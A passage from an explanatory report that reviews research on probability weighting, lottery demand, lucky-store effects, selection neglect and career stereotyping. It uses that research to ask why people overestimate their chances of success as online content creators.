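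In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea objects that the median does not show how the rest of the group behaved. When he looked at averages, people who had made no errors on the questions still showed the fourfold pattern in mirrors. About three-quarters of their departures from expected value were in the direction prospect theory predicts, and their errors in mirrors still predicted their behaviour in lotteries.

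Neither result rules out careless answers as the explanation. For a mirror worth $2.50 on a scale from $0 to $25, nine-tenths of the possible answers are too high, so random answers would also mostly err in the direction that prospect theory predicts. As Simonsohn points out, the correlation could arise because people who answer carelessly about mirrors also answer carelessly about lotteries.

Oprea has a better case on the comprehension questions. He designed them to teach the rules, so participants received corrections and had to answer correctly before continuing. On the mirror questions, the error rate fell by more than half between the first question and the last, and only about 10% of participants consistently answered as if a mirror were a lottery. Excluding everyone who made even one early mistake therefore probably removes many people who understood the task by the time it began.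 When Oprea used narrower definitions of confusion, even the median valuation of mirrors followed prospect theory.

Oprea and Simonsohn agree that noise can look like probability weighting and that researchers have paid too little attention to it. Oprea counts a lazy guess as a response to complexity, while Simonsohn calls it measurement error. They disagree about how much of the earlier evidence noise explains. Simonsohn writes that researchers have replicated the basic patterns in dozens, possibly hundreds, of studies. The low rate of incoherent answers in earlier work also suggests that confusion was much less common there.

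Asking people to choose between two options avoids part of the problem. If people choose at random between a certain $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25, about half will take each, so noise cannot create a majority for the long shot. According to Simonsohn, Wu ran such an experiment and found more risk seeking for unlikely gains than for likely ones in lotteries, but no such difference in mirrors. That supports a real effect of risk, but only about half of the participants took the 10% lottery, so they did not show a strong preference for long shots. Oprea cites a similar experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly the same choices in lotteries and mirrors, so the evidence from simple choices is mixed too.

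A much larger study comes closer to the critics' position. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared risky choices with riskless ones that looked similar, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. It examined people's reluctance to take small gambles and the common ratio effect, in which people change their preference between two gambles when the chances of winning each fall by the same proportion. When the researchers made the absence of risk obvious, or looked only at tasks that people had understood, these patterns stayed strong in risky choices and became much weaker in riskless ones. Neither pattern is a direct test of long shots, but the results show that people can choose similarly in lotteries and mirrors because they mistake one for the other.

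### Is probability weighting a mistake?

Even if Oprea is right about the mirrors, prospect theory could still describe people's choices correctly. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues that Oprea's findings support it. Kahneman and Tversky never presented probability weighting as rational, and wrote in 1979 that such departures from standard theory must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also derived the theory from general features of perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature, so they would have expected similar patterns in decisions without risk. In Wakker's view, complexity helps explain why people overweight small chances, but overweighting still describes what they do.

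Oprea's reply is compatible with much of this. He presents his results as evidence about why people behave as the theory describes, and says he never claimed that lotteries and mirrors were the same. Wakker accepts that the experiment had problems and calls for more careful ones. So none of them denies that people often pay too much for a small chance when an experimenter asks them to value it. The dispute matters for creators because they may need better information if they are making a mistake, but may not if they deliberately prefer long shots.

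### How noise and complexity could produce overweighting

Several theories explain how a person could overweight a small chance without liking risk. Oprea reviews a group of them based on imprecise perception, in which the mind registers a number such as 0.001 only roughly and compensates by shifting its estimate towards what it normally expects. If it normally expects moderate chances, it overestimates small ones and underestimates large ones.

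A slight pull toward one-half is enough to make people greatly overweight very small chances. Suppose someone's estimate is a weighted average of the stated chance (97.3%) and a default of one-half (2.7%). A chance of 0.001 then becomes about 0.0145, which is the weight in Tversky and Kahneman's formula. A chance of 0.4 becomes 0.403, a change too small to notice. The published models are more elaborate than this average, but it illustrates why imprecision especially distorts estimates of long shots.

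In another theory from Oprea's review, people give a $100,000 prize more weight because it stands out against an outcome of nothing and draws more of their attention. In yet another, people make random errors but avoid valuations outside the range of possible payoffs. They would value a 10% chance of $25 at somewhere between $0 and $25, so their errors can go further above its average payoff of $2.50 than below it.

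Complexity can also make a long shot less attractive. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) models a person as calculating a gamble's expected utility and then subtracting a cost for its complexity. Under this model, if Ben valued every dollar equally, his chance would be worth $100 minus that cost, so he would be less willing to post. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) measures complexity by how far a gamble is from a guaranteed payment, taking account of both the probabilities and how different the outcomes seem. It also describes related models in which people value complex gambles less.

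Deciding whether to post for a year is far more complicated than valuing 100 boxes. If people respond to complexity with rough guesses that fall too close to the middle, they may overvalue posting even more than they overvalue lotteries in a laboratory. But if complexity puts them off, many may never start. Experiments with stated odds and small prizes cannot show which effect is stronger among creators.

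### What would clearer information change?

Suppose a platform published the average loss of $400 alongside the odds, which Ben already knows. He will post anyway if he simply likes long shots, but if he has never worked out what his chance is worth, he should see the mistake and stop.

Clear information that reduces careless decisions could lower or raise participation, depending on how many people would post if they thought carefully. Suppose that 100 people in 1,000 would do so, but 200 of the 1,000 decide by tossing a coin instead. Half of those 200 post, along with 80 of the other 800, which makes 180 in all. If clear information led everyone to think carefully, participation would fall to 100. But if 600 people would post after careful thought, perhaps because they enjoy it, the same carelessness would reduce participation to 580, and clear information would raise it to 600.

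The available evidence suggests that people don't overvalue small chances simply because they miscalculate the expected value. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study overvalued small chances even when they were shown the expected value, and Oprea cites three other studies in which showing people expected values had little effect on how they valued lotteries. He does not take this as proof that people like risk. A person who knows that a chance is worth $100 on average still has to decide how much they care about the risk, and may guess at that too. Asking people how sure they are of their choice may do little to show whether they are guessing, because Bernheim and colleagues found that people often report low confidence when they are only unsure how a gamble will turn out.

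Experience may reduce overweighting more than being told the odds does. Oprea cites research in which probability weighting weakened as people gained experience. When people learn the odds by trying a gamble repeatedly, they can even give rare outcomes too little weight. A beginner who posts every week gets this kind of experience, but may have put in much of the time and effort before learning anything from it.

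Researchers could test whether people become creators partly because they overestimate what they will earn. They could show a random half of would-be creators the earnings of people who started a year earlier, ask everyone what they expect to earn, and then record who posts. If the figures lowered expectations and fewer people posted, overestimated earnings would be part of the explanation. If expectations fell but just as many people posted, the researchers would still have to distinguish people who give too much weight to a chance they understand from people who would post for no money.

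## What does lottery play show about the demand for long shots?

Experimenters rarely test chances below 1%, but lotteries sell much smaller ones to millions of people every week. Their odds follow from the rules of the game, so researchers can work out what a ticket is worth on average. In early 2020, a $2 ticket for Powerball, one of the two largest games in the United States, carried a 1-in-292-million chance of the jackpot. Its expected value was about 63 cents, half of it from the jackpot, so buyers lost an average of $1.37. Americans spend more than $100 billion a year on lotteries of all kinds, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Do People Play the Lottery?*

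Total lottery sales cannot show why people buy. Some buyers may, like Ana, greatly overestimate their chance of winning, while others may, like Ben, know the odds and buy anyway. Researchers have learned more by studying how sales respond to changes in prizes and prices and by asking buyers what they believe.

### How jackpots and prices affect sales

In *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2025) studied 2,035 draws of the two large lottery games, Powerball and Mega Millions, between June 2010 and February 2020. Heavy sales also make a jackpot larger, so simply comparing sales with jackpots would be misleading. When nobody wins, the prize money rolls over to the next draw, so two draws with the same chance of producing a winner can lead to very different jackpots by luck. The researchers measured how sales responded to these random differences.

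The estimate of how price affects demand comes from Powerball and Mega Millions, which doubled their ticket prices from $1 to $2 in 2012 and 2017, respectively. After allowing for changes in the jackpot, the number of tickets sold fell by about 40%.

California provided a third natural experiment. Most states fix the second prize, usually at $1 million, but California's law requires winners to split a pool, so its second prize also rolls over. In 2014, Powerball's second prize there ranged from $183,000 to $7.7 million and its expected value from about 3 cents to $1, but sales hardly responded to these changes.

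The table converts the estimates into changes that are each worth 10 cents per ticket on average. The price figure assumes that a small cut would have an effect proportional to that of the $1 increases.

| Change | Effect on ticket sales |
|---|---|
| Jackpot's expected value rises by 10 cents | +19% |
| Price falls by 10 cents | +5% |
| Second prize's expected value rises by 10 cents (California) | +1%, not distinguishable from zero |

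Buyers responded over three times as strongly to the jackpot as to the price. Someone who considered only expected value would have responded equally to all three changes, and a risk-averse person would have responded most to the price cut, because it is certain.

Lottery players may pay little attention to the odds. Mega Millions lengthened its jackpot odds from 1 in 176 million to 1 in 259 million in 2013, and Powerball went from 1 in 175 million to 1 in 292 million in 2015, both without changing the ticket price. Longer odds mean fewer winners, so more money rolls over and jackpots grow. Sales rose by more than the jackpots' expected value could explain, but roughly in line with their size. Lockwood and colleagues note that this would happen if people responded to the size of the jackpot and ignored the chance of winning it.

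### Why the standard formulas do not fit

The strong response to jackpots suggests that people overweight the chance of winning one. To estimate by how much, Lockwood and colleagues used this relationship:

response to jackpot / response to price = (weight / probability) × relative value of an extra dollar to a jackpot winner

The last term compares the value of one more dollar to someone who has just won with its value to the same person before winning. If the two values were equal, the estimates would imply a weight about five times the probability, after allowing for tax on winnings. But buyers would then value the jackpot at only about $1, which would not explain why they pay $2.

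Lockwood and colleagues assume that an extra dollar matters much less to a multimillionaire, so the weight must be far larger to produce the same response. They estimate it at 221 times the probability, as though the chance of winning were about 1 in 1.3 million. A calculation in their appendix gives 311 times. Both figures depend heavily on how fast they assume the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. The evidence that people overweight the chance of winning is much better than the evidence for any particular multiple.

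People respond more to the jackpot than to the second prize, which the usual theory has trouble explaining. With the value of g that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, their formula weights the jackpot at about 2,000 times its probability and the second prize at about 500 times, so people should care a great deal about both. An extra dollar also means more to someone who wins $1 million than to someone who wins $100 million. Under Lockwood and colleagues' assumptions, all three of the standard formulas they tried imply a stronger response to the second prize than to the jackpot.

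When g is changed to match the jackpot, the weight on the second prize is still far too high. Another well-known formula can match both prizes, but only with settings that imply a person would pay at most $1 for a 90% chance of $100.

The formula that does fit is simpler. The weight on any prize below the jackpot is 0.35 times its probability, p, and the jackpot gets a small fixed bonus as well:

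weight on jackpot = 0.000000755 + 0.35 × p

The bonus is tiny, but it is more than 200 times the probability of winning. People might behave this way if they cared about having some chance at the jackpot but not about how large that chance was.

These numbers do not carry over directly to creators. For Ben's 1-in-1,000 chance of $100,000, the bonus would make almost no difference, and he would weight the chance at about a third of its probability. If he valued every dollar equally, the chance would be worth $35 to him, and he would not give up $500 for it. Powerball sales are good evidence of overweighting at odds of 1 in 300 million, but they are almost no evidence of it at 1 in 1,000. The bonus might be larger for prizes that seem more within reach, but Powerball sales cannot show whether it is.

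Buyers might also ignore the second prize because they rarely hear about it. Billboards advertise the jackpot, while Californians have to work out the next second prize from the results of the last draw. Lockwood and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. If advertising a bigger second prize sold more tickets, operators could move money into it from the jackpot at no cost. Over the decade they mostly did the opposite, cutting the middle prizes in favour of the jackpot and the smallest prizes. This evidence is only suggestive, since operators can misjudge their customers.

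### What buyers believe

In April 2020, Lockwood and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative panel of Americans, with 2,879 usable responses, and surveyed most of them again a year later. People reported spending an average of $15 a month on lotteries, but more than 40% spent nothing and the top tenth of spenders accounted for 56% of the total. These reports were too low overall, since they imply national sales of $47 billion, while actual sales in 2019 were $87 billion.

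People with household incomes below $50,000 spent about $17 a month on lotteries, compared with $13 among those above $100,000. Poorer people may buy tickets because they cannot afford better entertainment. Another possibility is that people in financial trouble see a jackpot as a way out, which *Entertainment Poverty and the Demand for State Lotteries* (2014) calls a "hail-mary strategy". Under either explanation, people should buy fewer tickets as they become richer. But respondents whose incomes had risen over the past year tended to spend slightly more, and people expected almost no change in their spending if their income doubled. Neither result is strong evidence, because other circumstances change along with income and the second question was hypothetical.

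The survey measured six possible sources of bias. Four were associated with higher spending after the researchers allowed for differences in demographics and in how much people enjoyed the lottery:

- feeling that one plays too much, which the researchers treat as a sign of poor self-control
- wrong answers to questions about finance and arithmetic
- mistakes in statistical reasoning, such as thinking that a coin is due to land on tails after a run of heads
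- believing that lotteries pay out a larger share of their revenue in prizes

Spending had little or no association with the other two, which were expecting to win back more than the average player does and overestimating how much happiness a large win brings.

Most people in the survey underestimated lottery payouts. The average guess was that lotteries return 29% of their revenue in prizes, when the true figure was 60%. This does not fit the idea that buyers simply think lotteries are a better deal than they are. But the 60% includes scratch cards, which pay out more, and 29% would have been about right for Powerball and Mega Millions alone. A person can also guess the average payout correctly and still greatly overestimate their chance of winning the jackpot, and the survey did not cover beliefs about that chance.

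### Where the 43% figure comes from

Lockwood and colleagues predict that Americans would spend 43% less on lotteries if they were unbiased. They first estimated how spending varied with each of six measures of bias, holding the other measures, demographics and preferences constant. They then predicted what each person would spend with perfect self-control, the best financial and statistical scores in the sample, and correct beliefs on the remaining measures.

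For example, a woman who spends $20 a month might have financial and statistical scores that are each two standard deviations worse than the best, and no other bias. The estimates associate one standard deviation with a difference in the logarithm of spending of about 0.12 for the financial score and 0.10 for the statistical score, so her total difference is about 0.45. The researchers add $1 to everyone's spending because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Her predicted spending with the best scores is therefore $21 / e^0.45 − $1, or about $12.40. Adding up the differences between actual and predicted spending for everyone and dividing by total spending gives the 43%.

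Some of the corrections work in the other direction. People underestimate payouts, so correcting this alone would raise predicted spending. The prediction also holds spending at zero for people who buy no tickets, so it leaves out anyone who might start playing after learning that payouts are higher than they thought.

The calculation treats the associations as causes, and Lockwood and colleagues warn that they may not be. Someone who is bad at arithmetic may differ from other people in ways the survey didn't measure. People who spend a lot also have more reason to say that they play too much, so some of the association between self-control and spending could arise because spending affects the answer. But random errors in the answers can make real associations look weaker, and correcting for them raises the estimate to 47%.

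Even if 43% is exactly right for lotteries, it combines the effect of misjudging small chances with the effects of poor self-control and weak financial knowledge, which could influence spending in other ways. It therefore does not mean that 43% of creators would stop posting if they knew the odds.

### Anticipatory utility and entertainment

The remaining 57% includes everything the bias measures did not capture. Lockwood and colleagues attribute it to other factors such as entertainment and anticipatory utility, the pleasure of imagining a win before the draw. If people enjoy thinking about life with $100 million, and that pleasure does not depend much on the odds, they will respond strongly to the jackpot and behave as if they overweighted a tiny chance, even if they know the odds.

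The survey offers some direct support. The bias measures alone explained 16% of the variation in spending, and adding measures of enjoyment and risk aversion raised this to 36%. Agreeing that the lottery seems fun predicted spending much better than enjoying the thought of winning. After the researchers corrected for random errors in the answers, the association between spending and enjoying the thought of winning was no longer statistically significant. The evidence is therefore stronger for enjoyment in general than for daydreaming. However, people who already play may be more inclined to call the lottery fun.

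Lockwood told Knowledge at Wharton that he began as a sceptic and came to believe players' enjoyment was real. Most buyers in the surveys were comfortable with what they spent, unlike many people asked about smoking or drinking. In the researchers' model, bias accounts for about 30% of the gap between the jackpot's weight and its probability, and legitimate preferences such as anticipatory utility account for the rest. But the model derives that split from the 43% estimate, so the split is not independent evidence.

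In the same model, current Powerball and Mega Millions designs appear to raise welfare overall, mostly by raising money for state governments. Buyers gain much less than they think. If bias were twice as large as estimated, the heaviest spenders would be worse off for playing, and at about 2.2 times the estimate, the games would do more harm than good overall. Lockwood and colleagues therefore suggest that monthly spending limits could help by protecting heavy spenders while still allowing an occasional ticket.

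### Lucky shops in Texas

People also respond to other people's wins. Guryan and Kearney found in *Gambling at Lucky Stores* (2008) that after a Texas shop sold a large winning ticket, its sales of that game were 12 to 38% higher the following week, relative to other shops. Some of the increase lasted up to 40 weeks, even though each ticket had the same chance of winning wherever it was sold.

This is unusually good evidence of cause and effect. Busy shops are more likely to sell a winning ticket, but among shops that sell the same number of tickets in a week, luck decides which one does. Winning shops had no unusual growth in sales beforehand. The sales records covered all 24,400 lottery retailers in Texas from January 2000 to June 2002. An earlier version of the paper, *Lucky Stores, Gambling, and Addiction* (2005), gives the results for each game:

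| Game | Range of jackpots | Increase in the shop's sales of that game |
|---|---|---|
| Cash Five | $8,888 to $93,201 | 12% |
| Texas Two Step | $200,000 to $1.6 million | 22% |
| Lotto Texas | $1.03 million to $51 million | 38% |

The response was larger in areas with more people who had not finished high school, more elderly people and more households on public assistance.

Guryan and Kearney conclude that buyers mistakenly believe a shop has become lucky after it sells a winning ticket. Sales patterns across games and shops do not fit most versions of the alternative explanation, that the win advertised the lottery. If a win mainly reminded people that the lottery existed, neighbouring shops should have gained about as much as the winning one, and they gained far less. Guryan and Kearney also surveyed retailers by phone and found that they all used the same official advertising materials.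 The one important difference was that winning shops announced their wins, and it is hard to see why that would draw customers from other shops unless those customers thought the luck might continue.

Publicity still matters because the announcement tells people which shop sold the ticket, and the false belief that luck will repeat gives them a reason to go there. But people do not always expect luck to repeat. Earlier studies of lotteries in Maryland and New Jersey found that players bet less on a number after it had won. Random success can therefore attract people or put them off, so researchers need to measure the response in each setting.

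### Does a win raise sales nearby?

In *Is Lottery Gambling Addictive?* (2010), Guryan and Kearney found that in the week after a shop sold a winning ticket, total Lotto Texas sales in its postal area rose by 14%, so customers were not only switching shops. Sales at other shops in the area rose by about 5%. Those shops had not sold the winning ticket, so a belief that they were lucky cannot explain the increase. Guryan and Kearney suggest that the win drew attention to the lottery or made winning seem more likely.

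About half of the increase across the area remained after six months. People might have formed a habit, or they might still have been responding to the win. To separate these explanations, Guryan and Kearney compared the winning shops with neighbouring shops. The increases had different original causes, so they would not necessarily fade at the same rate. But after one month, the winning shops had kept about 72% of their initial increase and the neighbouring shops about 67%, and both increases continued to fade similarly, as we would expect if people had formed a habit.

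The test is not conclusive, because attention to a local win and belief in a lucky shop could fade at similar rates. Guryan and Kearney therefore describe their estimates as an upper limit on how habit-forming the lottery is. In 2005, they had found no clear evidence that the area-wide increase in sales lasted, though they warned their estimates were imprecise. The later paper groups sales by month to improve precision, but its estimates for a year or more after a win are still imprecise.

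The research also leaves open how much publicity about winners raises lottery sales nationally, because it compares areas with a winner to areas without one in the same period. If news of a huge win raised sales equally everywhere, the comparison would not detect it. The records also count tickets rather than buyers, so they cannot show whether wins attracted new players or led existing ones to buy more.

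### Two predictions about creators

If creators resemble lottery buyers, the largest incomes should attract more people than the middle ones do. A platform with $1 million to spend on bonuses could pay $1,000 each to 1,000 creators or $100,000 each to ten. Lottery sales suggest that the second plan would attract more newcomers. A platform could test this by offering different plans in similar regions. It would need to publicise both plans equally, since lottery buyers may ignore second prizes partly because they hear so little about them.

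There are good reasons the prediction might fail. Lottery players have about a 1-in-12-million chance of the second prize, while a beginner might have a 1-in-100 chance of earning a modest amount from posting. People may take that chance much more seriously, especially if they know someone who has earned money this way.

The Texas results suggest that a visible success should also lead people close to it to start posting. Among creators, closeness could mean living in the same town, attending the same school or being interested in the same subject. Researchers could count new accounts in towns where a local person suddenly attracts millions of views and compare the counts with those in similar towns where nobody does. But popular videos don't occur at random. A town with a lively music scene may produce both a hit and many new musicians, and bakers who see a bread-baking video become a hit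 may correctly infer that people want to watch more of them.

Platforms could run a better test because they choose how many people see each new post. They could give randomly chosen promising posts a larger first audience, then check whether the creators' friends and followers became more likely to start posting. They would also need to check whether the newcomers had moved from another subject or platform, as Guryan and Kearney did with neighbouring shops.

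## How do success stories change what people expect?

A winning lottery ticket drew customers to the Texas shop that sold it, although the win hadn't changed anyone's chances. A creator's success can be more informative because it may show others what audiences like. But people see far more successes than failures, and they may forget the failures they have seen or fail to account for the ones they never saw.

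### Ease of recall and selection neglect

In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It often works well because common things are often easier to remember, but so are vivid or repeated things. Someone who scrolls past 200 failed videos and then watches a creator tour her new house may remember only the house, and so overestimate how often creators succeed.

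Selection neglect means drawing conclusions from visible cases without considering why they are visible. It can mislead even a person with a perfect memory. Suppose 10,000 people post and 10 succeed. A viewer sees 8 successes and 8 failures, and remembers all 16. Half of the people she has seen succeeded, though only one in a thousand of those who posted did.

She could correct for this if she knew how visible each group was. She has seen 80% of the successes and about 0.08% of the failures, so a success was 999 times as likely to reach her as a failure. Since she has seen equal numbers of each, she could infer the true rate among everyone who posted, which is one success for every 999 failures.

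No viewer knows that number, and a partial correction leaves a large error. A viewer who guesses that successes are 100 times as visible as failures will put the chance of success at 1 in 101, about ten times too high. A guess of 49 times gives 1 in 50, which is what Ana believes. She may know that feeds favour hits and still underestimate how strongly.

Viewers can overestimate the chance of success because they forget failures they have seen or because they neglect selection, which means they don't account for failures they never saw. A list of everything she has watched would help a viewer who forgets failures, but one who neglects selection needs a count of everyone who tried, because most of the failures never appeared on her screen. Platforms promote posts that did well with earlier viewers, so ordinary scrolling produces a sample with too many successes even if nobody intends to mislead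 her.

### Betting on founders

In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) tested whether people discount success stories when they know someone chose the stories to make a point. They used stories about "unicorns", start-ups valued at more than $1 billion, and asked people to bet on whether a founder who finished college or one who dropped out was more likely to build one.

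The researchers randomly assigned participants to see five successful founders who had graduated, five who had dropped out, or no examples. Both sets of founders came from the same five companies, so differences between companies cannot explain differences in the bets. Spotify's founders, for instance, include Martin Lorentzon, who graduated, and Daniel Ek, who dropped out.

Participants who saw examples of one kind of founder, either graduates or dropouts, also read that plenty of unicorns had founders of the other kind. They then answered questions checking that they understood how one-sided the examples were. Each participant chose between an unnamed graduate and an unnamed dropout, and would receive $1 if the chosen founder had built a unicorn. The researchers explained that both founders would come from a representative database that excluded the examples. The main analysis covers the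 1,317 of 1,650 recruits who answered the questions correctly and understood how the bet would pay.

| Examples shown | Participants | Bet on the graduate | At least fairly confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 451 | 87% | 85% |
| None | 460 | 47% | 74% |
| Dropouts | 406 | 32% | 78% |

The choice of examples shifted the bets by 55 percentage points, even though everyone in the table had acknowledged that the examples were selected. Compared with showing no examples, examples of graduates moved bets by 40 points and examples of dropouts moved them by 15. The results were similar when Lifchits and colleagues included the people they had excluded.

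Many participants also gave causal explanations for their bets. Some wrote that graduating takes persistence and others that dropouts are more creative, although the researchers had suggested no reasons. People who saw no examples offered such explanations even more often, so the stories changed which explanation people gave but did not create the habit of explaining.

Beliefs probably changed less than bets did. Someone who thinks the two founders are equally likely to succeed still has to pick one, and five examples may be enough to decide the choice. Little money was at stake, since the researchers gave each founder a 1-in-500 chance of success, making either bet worth a fifth of a cent on average. But people who were merely breaking ties should have reported little confidence. On a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), the average was 45 among people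 who saw graduates and −21 among people who saw dropouts. At most about 3% of any group gave reasons suggesting they were trying to please the researchers.

The experiment measured beliefs about what causes success. Participants did not estimate how many start-ups become unicorns, so the results do not show that stories make success seem more common. Among creators, a story about someone who posted every day might convince viewers that daily posting works without changing their view of the overall odds. The story could still raise a viewer's expectations for herself if she plans to post every day and thinks this gives her an advantage.

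Lifchits and colleagues note that a feature does predict success if it is more common in a representative sample of successes than in the whole population. A viewer who has watched a handful of famous creators doesn't know how common it is in either group. Suppose that 60% of successful creators post daily, compared with 20% of all creators. Daily posters would then succeed six times as often as other creators. But if the overall success rate is 1 in 1,000, a daily poster's chance is only 3 in 1,000. Part of the difference could also arise because success gives creators the means to post more.

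Researchers could test whether success stories make success seem more common by showing stories about successful creators to a random half of a group. They could then ask everyone to estimate how many of 1,000 beginners will earn at least $10,000 in their first year.

### Learning from projects that went ahead

Selection neglect can also lead people to invest in ideas they should drop. *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel, 2018) gives an example in which half of all possible businesses are lucrative and half are poor. Would-be owners have only an impression of which kind theirs is. Lucrative businesses are equally likely to look good or middling, and poor ones are equally likely to look bad or middling. A business that looks middling therefore has a 50% chance of being lucrative.

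Suppose opening a business costs $60 and brings in $100 if it is lucrative and nothing if it is poor. A middling idea brings in $50 on average, which is less than it costs, so it is not worth opening. But a newcomer who does not know these odds might judge by existing businesses. Suppose experts run all of them, having opened only the ones that looked good to them, and every one is lucrative. The newcomer notices different features from the experts, so half of these businesses look middling to her. She concludes that middling ideas always succeed, expects her own middling idea to bring in $100, and opens the business.

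If everyone reasons as she does, some poor businesses open too, and the evidence becomes less favorable. Two-thirds of the businesses that look middling to her are then lucrative. She values her idea at about $67 and still opens the business, losing $10 on average. She never sees the middling ideas that other people dropped, which would have corrected her estimate.

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, tested the theory with 192 people in a Berlin laboratory. Three ten-sided dice decided the fate of each project, which succeeded if they added up to at least 22. Participants saw one of the dice and decided whether to invest. In the later rounds, investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40. If the visible die shows s, then:

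chance of success = (s² − s) / 200

An 8 gives a 28% chance and an average return of about €0.95, which is less than the cost, while a 9 gives a 36% chance and about €1.22. Someone who cares only about the average return should therefore invest on a 9 or a 10, which come up 20% of the time.

Participants knew how the dice worked, so they could have calculated this. They could also look at the results of earlier projects faced by the other two members of their group. In most versions of the game, those two had each seen a different die. The table shows how often people invested in the last five rounds.

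| Past projects that participants could see | How often they invested |
|---|---|
| All of them | 28% |
| Only those in which the others had invested | 36% |
| The same, but one of the others was a computer that saw all three dice | 42% |
| Only those in which the others had invested, and everyone saw the same die | 29% |

Hiding the rejected projects raised investment by 8 percentage points. The theory predicts a rise from 20% to 50% if everyone had taken the visible projects at face value, so the average participant was far from completely naive. People who saw every project also invested more often than the predicted 20%. Barron and colleagues suggest that some of them simply liked investing, but that would not explain why hiding the rejected projects raised investment.

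The computer had advance information about which projects would succeed and invested only in those. Participants knew this but still invested more after seeing its perfect record. Skilled people can therefore make the results that others see more misleading. An experienced creator who drops weak ideas before filming them may have the same effect on beginners, who see only the ideas that she thought would work.

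A second experiment, run online, separated beliefs from a taste for risk. Participants made an investment decision based on past projects, then faced nearly identical lotteries with stated odds. One lottery used the odds a person would infer after fully correcting for selection, and another used the odds they would infer by taking the visible projects at face value. Barron and colleagues compared each person's choices and found that a large majority were at least partly naive about selection. Since the tasks differed only in what people knew about the odds, the error must have come from their beliefs, which makes it more like Ana's mistake than Ben's. The error shrank but did not disappear when the process behind the projects was simpler.

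Some people may avoid selection neglect altogether. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by Benjamin Enke in which most participants either ignored selection completely or allowed for it fully. The paper also suggests that clear reminders should make the error less common. Reminders did not prevent large shifts in the founder experiment, perhaps because participants had no better information. Someone who notices the selection in the dice game can calculate the right answer, but someone who knows that five founders are a biased sample still doesn't know what an unbiased sample would look like.

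Creator platforms may mislead people more than the dice game did. The game hid only projects that nobody had chosen, and many of the visible ones had failed. A feed also hides many projects that people pursued but that failed.

### The jobs that come to mind

College students make a similar mistake when they think about where a subject will lead. Conlon and Patel, in *What Jobs Come to Mind?*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026, asked first-year students at Ohio State University what share of US graduates in various subjects work in particular careers. They also used national surveys in which more than 9 million first-year students, over 40 years, named the career they expected to have. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes these figures from the published article:

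| Subject and typical career | Graduates in that career | Average estimate at Ohio State | Students nationally who expected it for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art: artist | 17% | 53% | 65% |
| Journalism: journalist | 4% | 47% | 42% |
| Psychology: counsellor | 21% | 43% | 62% |
| Political science: lawyer | 16% | 38% | not quoted |
| Biology: doctor | 23% | not quoted | 63% |

The national figure for journalism also includes communications students and people who expected to be writers.

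The national surveys probably exaggerate the error because students had to name one "probable" career. Suppose that 100 biology students each have a 40% chance of becoming a doctor and a 10% chance of each of six other jobs. All 100 might name medicine and about 40 would become doctors, but none would have misjudged the odds. Students in the Ohio State survey gave percentages instead, which avoids this problem. In a draft of the paper, Conlon and Patel (2023) report that these students overestimated the share of biology graduates who become doctors by 11 percentage points, compared with a gap of 40 points in the national data.

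The Ohio State students were also estimating what happens to graduates in general, so confidence in their own ability cannot explain their answers. Conlon and Patel attribute the error to stereotyping. They define a subject's typical career as the one that is most common among its graduates relative to everyone else. In symbols, it is the career c with the highest value of:

P(c | studied the subject) / P(c | did not study the subject)

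In Conlon and Patel's model, students judge how likely a career is by trying to think of people who studied the subject and have that job. Biology brings doctors to mind easily because few doctors studied anything else. It does not bring business to mind, even though many biology graduates work in business, because graduates of every other subject do too. Memory is limited, so thinking of doctors makes students less likely to recall the biology graduates in business. The availability heuristic could work this way. The evidence includes a test of how closely students associated each subject with its typical career, in which stronger associations strongly predicted larger errors.

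The same model suggests that people will greatly overestimate how often posting leads to fame. Nobody becomes a famous YouTuber without posting videos, so fame is an extremely distinctive outcome of posting, whereas office jobs are common among both people who post and those who don't. Someone who imagines where a channel might lead is therefore likely to think of stars and forget the many creators who kept their day jobs. Conlon and Patel did not study creators, so this prediction still needs a test.

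The gaps between the careers students expect and the ones they get have changed little since at least the 1970s, so people can evidently form inaccurate career expectations without social media. Success stories in a feed may strengthen this tendency, but researchers should not assume that the feed created it.

### How many young people want to be influencers?

News reports often use surveys of ambitions as evidence that young people have unrealistic hopes of online fame. *More than half of Gen Zers want to become influencers* (Burleigh, 2026) cites a 2023 Morning Consult survey in which 57% of Generation Z, now in their teens and twenties, wanted to become influencers, as did 41% of adults overall. Roughly half of Generation Z said they would leave their current work for content creation if it paid enough to fund their lifestyle. Because that condition removes the risk, a person could say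 yes while believing they had almost no chance of earning that much.

Burleigh also reports that more than 30% of children aged 12 to 15 wanted to be YouTubers in 2025, according to Whop, an online marketplace company with a commercial interest in the subject. In the same data, 21% wanted to be TikTok creators, 20% doctors or nurses, 19% video game designers, 15% athletes and 14% teachers. These add up to more than 100%, so some children must have named more than one career, and naming a career did not mean they planned to pursue it.

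Smaller studies give a better idea of what children mean when they say they want to be influencers. *From Norway to Wisconsin, children want to be social media influencers* (Simoneau, 2026) describes surveys of more than 80 children aged 7 to 11 in Wisconsin and interviews with more than 60 in Norway. The children completed the sentence "When I grow up I would like to be …" and answered "How do you know about this job?" Some drew the YouTube or TikTok logo, and some said that YouTubers were famous and made lots of money. Others wanted to be footballers, pilots or princesses.

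Simoneau's team also held focus groups with more than 140 middle and high school students. He reports that over 60% of the students surveyed at those ages either wanted to be influencers or had chosen a career because of something they saw online. Because the figure combines these two groups, it does not show how many students want to be influencers. For example, it would include a student who wants to be a marine biologist because of online videos.

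Young people can also want a career without expecting to get it. None of these results shows what chance of success they think they have, and the argument about creators holds only if they misjudge that chance. Forecasts by people who already post come closer to measuring the expected chance, though they may differ from people who considered posting and decided against it.

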